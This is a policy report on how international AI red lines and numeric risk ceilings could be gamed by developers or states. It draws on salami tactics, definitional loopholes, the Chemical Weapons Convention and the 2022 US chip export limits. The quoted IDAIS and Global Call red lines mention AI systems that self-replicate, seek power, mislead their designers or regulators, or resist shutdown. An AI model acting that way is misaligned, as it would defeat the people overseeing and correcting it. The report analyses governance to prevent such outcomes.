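# Gaming a red line and gaming a risk estimate: how international limits on AI risk can be evaded, and which evasion is easier to detect

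## What the two kinds of limit are, and what counts as gaming them

Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to disasters that no single country could contain, for example by helping terrorists obtain a biological weapon, attacking critical infrastructure, or escaping human control. Since 2023, scholars and campaigners have proposed various international agreements to limit these risks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and gives several reasons for acting internationally, including that harm from AI does not stop at borders and that competing states may neglect safety.

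An international agreement on AI risk can set its limit in one of two forms. A red line forbids an activity, capability or use outright, whatever its estimated risk. A numeric ceiling permits an activity as long as the estimated probability of a stated harm stays below a figure, for example 1 in 10,000 a year. Gaming either limit means meeting it on paper while defeating its purpose. A company can game a red line by following its wording while still doing what its drafters meant to stop, and it can game a ceiling by choosing assumptions that bring its estimate below the figure.

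### Red lines

One influential set of red lines comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a forum of leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five. AI systems should not be able to replicate or upgrade themselves unless people explicitly approve and assist. None should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence. None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. None should be able to independently carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Finally, none should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

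The five red lines share a format but differ in what they prohibit. Three prohibit an ability, whether or not a system ever uses it. The line on power prohibits conduct, and the line on weapons mainly prohibits an effect on what people can do.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, took the idea to governments. It launched in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly, and by the following July it had more than 300 prominent signatories and over 90 supporting organisations. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". They endorse no list and leave the exact definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats, but their examples include bans on giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons and on developing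 systems that nobody could shut down immediately after losing control of them.

The first of these examples restricts a use and the second a behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a companion essay on the OECD's AI policy site, explains the difference using surveillance as the example. A red line on use bars people from deploying a system for mass surveillance, even if the system is capable of it. A red line on behaviour requires the developer to build a system that will not conduct such surveillance even when a user instructs it to. Existing rules mostly restrict uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that, in places that host no developer of the most advanced models, bans on particular uses outnumber bans on particular capabilities by almost four to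 one, which means that regulators can usually act only after the harm.

### Numeric ceilings

Other industries have long used ceilings on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites two. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those two figures, operators in many industries must reduce risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

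Koessler and her co-authors propose that AI companies and regulators begin to define limits of the same kind, which they call risk thresholds. In their example, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They leave both numbers blank because they think regulators are ultimately the legitimate ones to set them.

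Besides choosing a figure, the drafters of a ceiling must say which harms count, over what period and in what territory, and what the risk is measured against. Koessler and colleagues point out that a twelve-month window would fit the business year but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The figure also depends on whether harms are combined. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. Regulators disagree widely about how much risk to tolerate. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the ceilings for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million a year to one in a hundred billion.

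To check a planned activity against a ceiling, someone must estimate its risk. They usually do this with a risk model, which sets out a chain of events leading to the harm and gives each step a probability. For AI, the chain might run from a user's first idea for a weapon, through acquiring and preparing the material, to its release. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates too unreliable at present to decide anything alone. There are few past incidents to learn from, nobody can list every route to disaster, and companies would have an incentive to produce low figures. Koessler and colleagues still see advantages in a ceiling. It refers directly to harm, regulators can use it to compare cyberattacks with biological attacks in the same units, and a company must say what risk it will accept before it sees the result.

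### Compute and capability thresholds

Regulators find two kinds of threshold easier to apply than a bare prohibition or a probability. A compute threshold is set in the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer uses to train a model. A capability threshold is set at a level of tested ability, such as a certain skill at finding flaws in software. Both mark where a rule starts to apply, so they are not a third kind of limit. The rule may be a reporting duty, an inspection or an outright ban.

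Compute thresholds are already in law. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. Most of the proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues collected start lower, between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. At least one of them, a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, also sets a numerical red line, which would ban training any model with more than 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

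Regulators like compute because it is a physical resource with a concentrated supply chain, which makes it comparatively easy to find and count. But it is an indirect measure of danger. More computation tends to produce more capable models, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, but neither relationship is exact. Capability tests measure danger more directly, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators or companies first define a tolerable risk, then use risk models to find the capability level at which a system would exceed it, and mostly make their decisions by testing for that level. This approach still relies on a risk estimate, which is made when the capability threshold is set.

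### The state of negotiations in late 2026

The *Global Call* asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Its organisers had a more modest plan. They hoped the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance would produce a list of clear and verifiable lines at its July meeting in Geneva, and that by December either a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers would open the way to negotiations. Even then, a binding treaty would still be some way off.

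After President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a new US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to the White House. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a speech on 10 November in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

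Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the outcome looks more like a limit. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This is a red line on a use, and it reaches further than the two countries' 2024 understanding that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons. But Bessent described two different lines, one around any military decision and one around major actions only, and he did not define "major". The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi spoke of working together to prevent security risks and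 to keep AI under human control.

Neither government has announced, through these talks, a ban on developing any AI capability or a limit on the probability of any harm. Trump's position on going further is unclear. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report of his claim that he and Xi both want regulations. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

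National law does not fill the gap. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues catalogued in twenty jurisdictions are binding, and none of those jurisdictions outside the European Union legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

### Gaming, violation, error and adaptation

Gaming a limit is different from violating it, misreading it, or lawfully adapting to it. Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10^25 FLOP unless inspectors have approved it. A developer that secretly trains a model with three times as much computation violates the treaty. A developer whose engineers misread the counting rule, and so leave out some of the computation, makes an honest error. Such a mistake is plausible, since experts already disagree about whether a threshold should cover only the main training run or also the refinement that follows it. A third developer decides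 that a smaller, weaker model will serve its customers and trains that instead. This is lawful adaptation, and it achieves the treaty's purpose.

Now suppose a fourth developer also stays below 10^25, but does so by shifting much of the work into stages that the counting rule leaves out, and ends up with a model as powerful as those the treaty was meant to put before inspectors. Every figure it reports is true. Unlike the third developer, it defeats the purpose of the rule, which the rule's text may not state.

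In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke (2026) imagines an agreement in which governments cap training compute and raise the cap once some condition shows that the danger has receded. He predicts that companies with money at stake would work hard to satisfy the condition "irrespective of the intent behind it". He also notes that signatories might have different intents: one might fear extinction, another engineered pandemics, and a third unemployment. Parties that disagree about what a limit is for will disagree about which conduct defeats its purpose.

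Some cases are unclear even when everyone agrees on the purpose. As researchers find more efficient methods, a developer can use 10^24 FLOP to build a model that once needed 10^25. This has the same effect on the treaty as gaming, but the developer may have done only ordinary research. Drafters mostly treat this as a reason to revise the compute limit. Under one proposal, the parties would meet at least once a year to do so, and some researchers would revise it every few months.

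The purpose of a numeric ceiling is easier to identify than that of a red line, because the ceiling is defined in terms of the harm itself. Gaming the estimate is harder to identify, because an analyst who overlooks a route to disaster by mistake may submit the same document as one who knowingly leaves it out to lower the total. Only the second has gamed the ceiling.

### Developers and the states that host them

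Two kinds of actor can game an international limit. The more obvious one is the developer, which has a commercial interest in proceeding and knows more than any regulator about what its models can do and how customers use them.

The other is the state. Treaties bind governments, which must then write them into domestic law and apply them to the companies on their territory. A government can therefore define a forbidden activity narrowly in its law, or accept a company's figures without checking them, and report to the other parties that it complies. It may have strong reasons to do so. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believes this will expect a strict reading of a treaty to reduce its security and income, while the benefits are spread over the whole world.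 Finke argues that where states cannot switch off each other's computing infrastructure, the main penalty for breaking an agreement is damage to reputation. A state that games the agreement avoids much of that damage, because it can claim that it kept to the text.

Other countries have little power over a developer whose home government protects it. Schwab and colleagues describe their twenty jurisdictions as governing models built elsewhere, by companies that these governments can neither license nor tax. As a partial remedy, the IDAIS scientists have suggested making access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's regulations. A state might also game the system in other ways. Finke warns that an actor may spend resources to keep restrictions in force after AI development has become safe, and a country trailing in the race would have a motive to try.

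### Observed and estimated quantities

How easily a limit can be checked depends on whether compliance is measured by a quantity that an inspector can observe or by one that somebody must estimate, not on whether the rule contains a number. Bilge's draft sets a ban at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which an inspector with access to the data centre and its records can check by counting. A developer trying to evade the ban would stay just outside the boundary or dispute what falls within it, as people do with any prohibition. A probability ceiling also contains a number, but an inspector can't check it by counting because the probability has to be estimated.

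| Rule | Form | Number in the rule? | What an inspector must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP (Bilge's draft, in Scholefield and colleagues) | Red line | Yes | Operations used: a count |
| No AI authority to launch nuclear weapons (*Global Call*) | Red line | No | Who or what gives the order: observable in principle, behind military secrecy |
| No system able to copy itself without approval (IDAIS) | Red line | No | Test results, plus a judgment about what the tests missed |
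| No substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction (IDAIS) | Red line | No | How much further people get with the system than without it: an estimate |
| Public risk of death below 1 in 10,000 per plant-year (British nuclear rule, in Koessler and colleagues) | Numeric ceiling | Yes | A probability from a risk model: an estimate |

Capability thresholds fall between the two kinds of limit. Inspectors can observe a test score but must infer the ability behind it, and Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test question can change the result considerably. How much this inference matters depends on how hard testers try to bring out the most a model can do, which specialists call elicitation.

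The probability of a catastrophe is hard to observe because catastrophes are rare. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and the true risk is 1 in 100, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is still about 90 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent if developers had kept to the limit. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore give inspectors almost no evidence of whether developers had complied, so they would have to judge the developers' risk estimate by the reasoning behind it.

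Finke describes a related trade-off between accuracy, meaning how well a treaty condition tracks the real danger, and verifiability, meaning how plainly everyone can see whether a party has met it. A condition based on compute is easy to verify but tracks the danger poorly, while one based on the probability of catastrophe tracks it well but is hard to verify. Red lines can be of either kind. The IDAIS line against substantial help with weapons contains no number, but an inspector applying it would have to compare what people achieve with an AI system to what they would have achieved without one. Calculating the added risk for a numeric ceiling requires the same comparison.

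## Getting round a prohibition by small steps and by definition

A developer or government can get round a prohibition without openly breaking it, either by approaching the line so gradually that no single step seems worth a response, or by finding an activity that serves the forbidden purpose but falls outside the wording. Most of the theory about both methods comes from the study of borders and nuclear weapons, where states have tested each other's red lines for a century.

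### Small steps

The phrase "salami tactics" goes back at least to the late 1940s. According to Richard Maass, in *Salami Tactics*, the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to give up larger and larger parts of their own party, like slices of a salami. The economist Thomas Schelling (1966), in *The Art of Commitment*, gave the classic explanation of why this works, using the example of a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades, at first no deeper, and before long his parents are shouting at him not to swim out of sight.

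Each step goes unanswered partly because nobody can define a commitment in every detail. Schelling observed that even a government that has firmly promised to defend a border will not start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across it. Some trespasses are therefore too small to trigger the commitment, and usually neither side knows exactly where the threshold is. A challenger looks for it by probing in ways it can disown. It sends a patrol over the border, calls the crossing a mistake if the patrol meets resistance, and sends a larger one if it does not. Each unanswered crossing becomes a precedent for the next, and the defender never faces a single act that clearly calls for the response it promised.

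The other reason is that responding to a step usually harms the defender more than the step itself does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a line protects something worth 10 units to the defender, that the challenger takes 1 unit at a time, and that the defender loses 3 units by responding. A defender that weighs each step alone will always prefer losing 1 to losing 3, and after ten steps it will have lost all 10. If a response would certainly undo the first step and end the campaign, a defender that looks ahead should respond when it expects to lose more than 2 further units otherwise. If the response has only an even chance of working, that threshold rises to 5.

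Maass builds a formal model around the same comparison. One state decides whether to change the situation without permission, and its rival then decides whether to accept the change or retaliate, by force or by other means such as sanctions. From the model he derives five conditions that make salami tactics attractive:

- Retaliation would cost the rival a lot.
- The rival would find the step hard to reverse.
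- The step itself is cheap.
- The challenger can calm the rival's fear of further steps.
- The challenger expects the first gain to open the way to others.

A challenger can also try to create these conditions. It can build structures that nobody could remove without fighting, or present its aims as limited and legitimate, as Hitler did when he invoked national self-determination to justify annexing Austria. Maass illustrates the model with the American annexation of Florida in the 1810s and Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine. Two cases can show how the mechanism works but are too few to show how often it succeeds.

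Most of the five conditions could hold for an AI agreement. A government that bans a widely used model hurts the businesses that rely on it. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot take them back. A company can also truthfully describe each new model as a modest improvement on the last, and it always plans a successor. Building the models is expensive, but the company would spend most of that money anyway.

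A developer may cross a line by small steps without meaning to. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety and helped organise the *Global Call*, doubts there will be a sharp break between today's models and superhuman ones. He thinks developers could pass a point of no return without noticing, and he wants governments to agree on red lines well before that point.

Salami tactics can also fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba, and that the Korean War may have begun as an incident its planners hoped would stay too small to provoke an American response. He suggested that a defender who cannot make every detail of a commitment clear might gain from a reputation for occasionally overreacting, because challengers would then be less willing to test the grey areas. An international inspectorate could hardly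 follow this advice. Its authority depends on treating like cases alike, and a government would have good reason to leave the agreement if the inspectorate punished one of its companies for a trivial step.

### Four weaknesses of a red line

Scholars differ on how common salami tactics are. Maass calls them a common form of international competition, and he counts patrols and construction projects as slices. The political scientists Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller, who looked at territory alone, found only a handful of cases since 1918 in which one state repeatedly took land from another in peacetime. These include Germany in the 1930s and the Spratly Islands, where several states have taken reefs and islets over decades. States much more often take one small piece and stop.

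Altman (2018), *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, calls such a move a fait accompli and explains it with an armed robber who wants a rich man's wallet. The robber can shoot the man, threaten him until he hands the wallet over, or grab the wallet and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back. A state that makes the third choice only needs the loss to be too small for its rival to fight over, and the rival does not have to believe any threat beforehand.

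In his doctoral thesis, Altman (2015), *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger looking for such gains and a defender setting red lines to prevent them. Red lines fail, he argues, when they have any of four weaknesses:

- **Arbitrary.** Nothing distinguishes the line from other places where the defender might have drawn it, so going slightly past it does not seem to change anything important. Arbitrary lines invite salami tactics.
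- **Imprecise.** The parties cannot tell exactly where the line runs, and a challenger can act in the uncertain zone and claim to have respected it.
- **Unverifiable.** The defender cannot establish whether anyone has crossed. The soldiers without insignia who took over Crimea in 2014 gave Russia a period in which it could deny that they were its own.
- **Incomplete.** The line is clear, but it leaves open another way to the same gain.

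A red line can have each of these weaknesses to varying degrees. Stating the line publicly does not remove them, because a government can make a vague demand in public.

Altman tested the theory on declassified documents about the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and on a dataset of every land grab since 1918. In Berlin, each side looked for a move that the other could not block without shooting first. The Soviet Union closed the land routes to the western sectors without attacking the garrisons there, and Western governments replied with an airlift, which Soviet forces could have stopped only by firing on aircraft.

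Altman looked for two kinds of geographical grey area in the land grabs: islands lying awkwardly between two countries' main territories, and borders whose course was ambiguous. Two-thirds of the land grabs targeted one or the other. He also found that states gained territory by fait accompli about nine times as often as by threats, according to an article of his that Maass cites. Victims of island seizures rarely fight back. Of the 36 island seizures since 1918 in Altman's 2018 count, only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to a war, and no third country fired a shot to defend the victim. The data have since grown to 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, according to Dartmouth College's Dickey Center.

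The two-thirds figure probably overstates the effect of unclear lines. Ambiguous borders and stray islands are also where two states have rival claims, so a state may seize them because it believes it owns them, and would have done so even if the line had been clear. A critic in War on the Rocks also points out that most of the cases involve small islands or rugged, thinly populated land. They are better evidence about small gains at the edge of a dispute than about anything a state considers vital, which might well include a very powerful AI system.

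Altman and Miller extended the theory to red lines against the spread of nuclear weapons, which is closer to AI because the defender wants to stop a capability rather than troop movements. A ban on nuclear tests does well on three of the four counts. A test is an unmistakable event, seismic stations can usually detect it, and it leaves little room to argue about whether it happened. But the ban is badly incomplete, because a state can build a weapon without testing it. Israel also relied on a definition. It promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and in 1968 its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, indicated to American officials that an untested, unannounced weapon would not count as introduced.

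A ban on building a weapon would close this gap, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a state had complied. Even decades later, scholars disagree over which states tried to build one. Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan are listed in one standard dataset as having pursued nuclear weapons and in another as having only explored the idea. Governments have therefore also limited materials and equipment, for example by restricting how far Iran may enrich uranium. A percentage limit is precise but arbitrary, and a limit that covers only reactors and plutonium leaves uranium enrichment open as another route to a bomb.

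Every line that Altman and Miller considered has at least one of the four weaknesses. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thinks that refining the line is often not the best use of a negotiator's effort. He argues that American debates during the Cold War focused on loopholes in arms control agreements and paid too little attention to the Soviet Union's goals, which determined whether the loopholes mattered. In his view, the early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb repeated the mistake by concentrating on where to draw the line.

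Altman calls a clear public policy "no panacea". He recommends tripwires, such as the Western garrison in Berlin, which a challenger cannot advance past without triggering a response. The nearest equivalent in an AI treaty would be an automatic response, such as an inspection whenever a developer reaches a specified point. The other parties would then not have to decide each time whether a small step is worth a dispute.

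### Applying the test to proposed AI red lines

Three of the *Global Call*'s examples show how the weaknesses appear in AI.

The line on self-replication would prohibit systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. It is imprecise because "significantly" has no agreed meaning and copying covers anything from duplicating a file to keeping itself running unaided on rented computers. It is also arbitrary, because models improve steadily on the tests researchers use to measure these abilities and no score marks a natural break. Finally, if the treaty does not say how specific an approval must be, a company can give one general approval in advance and let a system improve itself for months without a human considering any particular change.

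The example on weapons of mass destruction would prohibit deploying systems that facilitate the development of such weapons. Even a chemistry textbook does this to some extent, so the line is imprecise unless its drafters say how much help is too much, and any threshold they choose will be somewhat arbitrary. The line is also incomplete because it restricts only deployment, so a company could still build the system and use it internally. As with the IDAIS line on weapons, inspectors could only estimate whether a system had crossed this one.

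The line on shutdown would prohibit developing systems that nobody could immediately switch off after losing meaningful control of them. This is the least arbitrary of the three, since being able to stop a machine differs in kind from being unable to. But its key terms, "immediately" and "meaningful control", are open to argument, and testing the off switch while everything is working shows little about what would happen once control was lost. The line would also miss a system that operators could technically switch off but never would, because a hospital network or power grid had come to depend on it too heavily. Nobody can shut down every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a strict reading would forbid publishing the weights of any system that might escape control. Many governments and companies that favour open models would reject that reading.

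Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made a similar complaint when the *Global Call* appeared. He argued that a red line should mark an identifiable event after which governments take drastic action, and that almost none of the examples did. He thought AI had arguably crossed the weapons line already and that people were already using it for mass surveillance. To show how little the format excluded, he invented three more red lines, against AI that threatens many jobs, spreads inaccurate information or takes water from communities short of it. He considered all three terrible policies but could find nothing in the organisers' definition that ruled them out. He also feared that people had signed in support of very different things and would fall out over it later.

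Segerie replied that the vagueness was deliberate. His team was unsure of the right wording and thought some versions would do more harm than good, so it left the wording to negotiators. He conceded that lines on AI behaviour have a problematic grey area but denied that a line needs a natural break. Nuclear and aviation regulators set limits such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, he said, and the exact figure matters less than having one. He suggested that a treaty state its lines in general terms and leave a technical body to turn them into tests and revise the tests as the science develops. As an example of a sharper line, he cited OpenAI's statement that it would halt further development if a model could fully automate AI research, until it had specified adequate safeguards. One sign of such automation would be a generation's worth of progress taking a fifth of the time it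 took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

Segerie's reply partly answers the objection. Parties can agree on an arbitrary line and enforce it, as governments do with speed limits, if they can see when someone crosses it and respond every time. In Altman's terms, precision and verification can make up for arbitrariness. But the regulators' limit in Segerie's example is a numeric ceiling on risk, and inspectors cannot observe a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe as they can a nuclear test. So Habryka's doubt remains about whether there is a clear event to respond to. Segerie's technical body would make the lines more precise, but it would also decide questions the governments had been unable to settle, and the governments would have good reason to fight over its membership and decisions.

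### Definitional loopholes and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Precise definitions help against vague claims of compliance, but they also make it easier to create something that serves the same purpose and falls outside the definition. For example, the 1994 US federal ban on assault weapons named particular models and banned others based on listed features, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Manufacturers went on selling similar rifles without those features. In the replies to a post by the lawyer Katalina Hernandez on how to define an AI ban, Hernandez argued that, whatever the gun law's flaws, its detailed definitions had made it workable as law. A commenter responded that much of it regulated appearance while more powerful hunting rifles remained legal, so it did little to reduce gun violence.

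The Institute for Law & AI calls the general problem "governance misspecification", borrowing from AI research, where "specification" means stating what a system is supposed to do. A rule is misspecified when its wording does not match its purpose. The Institute's AI examples include compute thresholds, which use the size of a training run as a proxy for danger.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, guards against this problem by combining a broad definition with a list. Its definition of a chemical weapon covers every toxic chemical and its precursors, unless a state intends them for purposes the convention permits, such as medicine, industry or protection against chemical attack, and holds them in types and quantities that fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. An annex contains three schedules of named chemicals, which determine most of what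 industry must routinely declare and inspectors must check. A chemical missing from the schedules can therefore still be a forbidden weapon.

The Novichok nerve agents tested this design. Soviet chemists began developing them in the 1970s, and a Russian scientist, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in the early 1990s, but the schedules did not list them. In March 2018 attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. If the convention had prohibited only the chemicals on its schedules, Russia could have argued that the treaty did not cover the agent. The general purpose criterion ruled out that argument. Russia instead denied involvement, so the dispute was about who had carried out the attack.

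In November 2019 the convention's members changed the schedules for the first time, adding two groups of Novichok agents and some related chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. After the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the convention, found an agent in his samples that was structurally similar to the newly listed ones but not on the amended schedules. For the second time, the schedules had missed an agent of this family that the general purpose criterion covered.

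An AI agreement with this structure would forbid pursuing a given end by any technical means, and would use a list of tests and computing limits only to decide who must report and whom inspectors visit. The *IDAIS* statement already partly does this in its line on weapons of mass destruction, because that line refers to violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which are themselves broad prohibitions.

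Under the chemical treaty, the quantity of a chemical that a state holds helps to show whether its claim about purpose is true. A state with tonnes of a nerve agent cannot plausibly say that it is testing gas masks. A general AI model provides no such evidence, because the same weights may help a student with chemistry homework and a terrorist with a weapon, and the developer can sincerely say that it intends only the first. A purpose clause for AI would therefore have to cover a system's effects as well as its maker's intentions, and effects are harder to establish.

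### What a purpose clause costs

Drafters in other fields also use general clauses against circumvention. The European Union requires its members to ignore artificial arrangements if a main purpose is to gain a tax advantage that defeats the aim of the law. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which limited strategic nuclear weapons but never entered into force, committed the United States and the Soviet Union not to circumvent it through any other state "or in any other manner". Such clauses cover schemes that their drafters never imagined, but the parties then argue over what the purpose was and what defeats it. The United States had to reassure its NATO allies that the SALT II clause would not interfere with existing cooperation on weapons.

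In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor on the understanding that India would use it only for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in a nuclear device that it exploded in 1974 and called a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada had told India in 1971 that it would not accept this reading of their agreement, and it cut off nuclear cooperation after the test. No court or inspectorate had the authority to rule on what "peaceful" meant.

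The Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for law enforcement has caused similar trouble. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an incapacitating gas, and about 130 hostages died, most of them from its effects. Governments disagreed over whether the exception allowed the use of incapacitating chemicals. The members settled the question only in December 2021, 19 years later, when they voted, over Russia's opposition, that spraying them as an aerosol was not consistent with law enforcement.

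The debate over banning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work, involves the same trade-off. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024), a blogger listed the difficulty of defining AGI among the possibly fatal problems with a ban, but also asked whether vague definitions matter much when ordinary law is full of them. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, Hernandez (2025) replied that vagueness matters here because society can survive a court confusing murder with manslaughter, but not a mistake about a system that could kill everyone. She added that murderers face prison, whereas companies that break an AI rule are likely to face fines, which they may treat as a cost of doing business. She compared the likely result to corporate tax avoidance, in which multinationals legally avoid perhaps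 80 per cent of the tax the law was meant to collect.

Her sharpest criticism is of proposals that define forbidden AI by its result, as any AI that could lead to human extinction. She argued that such a rule cannot operate until the harm has happened, when nobody will be left to enforce it. This is too strong, because a ban on systems that *could* cause extinction applies beforehand if somebody estimates how likely extinction is. But a ban that depends on such an estimate works like a ceiling on risk and has the same difficulties.

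Hernandez would instead ban specific precursors and penalise violations whatever the developer's intent. Her tentative examples are the abilities to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale and deceive systematically. Her model is nuclear arms control, which she described as using exact figures, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres.

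The nuclear precedent supports Hernandez less than she suggests. The two quantities of material are guides that international inspectors use to decide how much missing material would be serious, and the missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement on exports. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make or acquire nuclear weapons, but does not define a nuclear weapon. Like the chemical convention, the nuclear system combines a broad prohibition with figures that guide inspectors. Drafters of an AI treaty could use her thresholds in the same way, without relying on them to define everything that is forbidden.

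Another commenter replied to Hernandez that most proposals for a ban are already stated in computing power or numbers of chips, and she conceded that she had been thinking mainly of how campaigners talk. A different commenter argued for starting with a deliberately too broad definition and narrowing it as researchers learn more, because the longer governments wait, the more power the affected companies will have to resist a ban. Such a definition would close many loopholes at once, but it would also forbid harmless work, and Hernandez thinks governments that want AI growth will reject a ban that does that.

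A lawyer who works in Tokyo offered Japan's tax authority as a counterexample to the claim that companies can always exploit a vague rule. The authority often decides for itself when a scheme that keeps to the letter of the law has broken its spirit. It also publishes answers to companies' questions about how it reads the rules, but it isn't bound by those answers if a company exploits them in bad faith. The lawyer thought a treaty with such an enforcer could prohibit dangerous AI in very general terms. Hernandez worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with laxer rules, and the lawyer agreed that a worldwide ban would need an enforcer with worldwide power. No such enforcer exists for AI, so each government would interpret a purpose clause for the companies on its own territory.

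## Staying just below a measurable threshold

Drafters can avoid arguments about purpose by limiting something that inspectors can measure, such as the speed of a chip, the number of operations in a training run or the purity of a batch of uranium. Such a limit leaves little to dispute, but everyone also knows exactly how much they may do, and some who would otherwise have gone further stop just below it.

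Suppose a chip earns its maker $100,000 in a certain market for every point of performance, and a government bans chips scoring 4,800 or more from that market. A chip that scores 4,790 earns $479 million there, and one that scores 4,810 earns nothing. A company whose design scores slightly over the limit will reduce its performance to get under it. Even a company whose best chip scores 16,000 will build a slower version for that market, as long as the redesign costs less than the slower chip would earn. If the government instead charged a fee that rose with every point, no single point would matter much, so designs would not cluster at any particular score.

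Building the slower chip is usually lawful because the rule defines the offence by a number. If the limit is 4,800, a chip that scores 4,790 is allowed, and companies need to know in advance which products could get them prosecuted. Often the government also wanted companies to build the slower chip, and in those cases building it is adaptation rather than gaming.

### Nvidia and the chip limits of 2022

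American export controls on AI chips are a well-documented case, because the government published its limits and companies openly sold the chips they had built to fit. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the branch of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It wanted to keep China from using them for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a seller needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, for any chip that met both of two conditions:

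- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
- Its processing score was 4,800 or more. The score multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length of each operation in bits, so 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits gives exactly 4,800.

BIS anticipated some evasion. It scored each chip on the highest speeds its manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, and it covered chips that somebody could reprogram to reach the limit. But it required both conditions, so it left out any chip with slow connections, however fast the chip computed. This made some sense, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections hold back the whole group.

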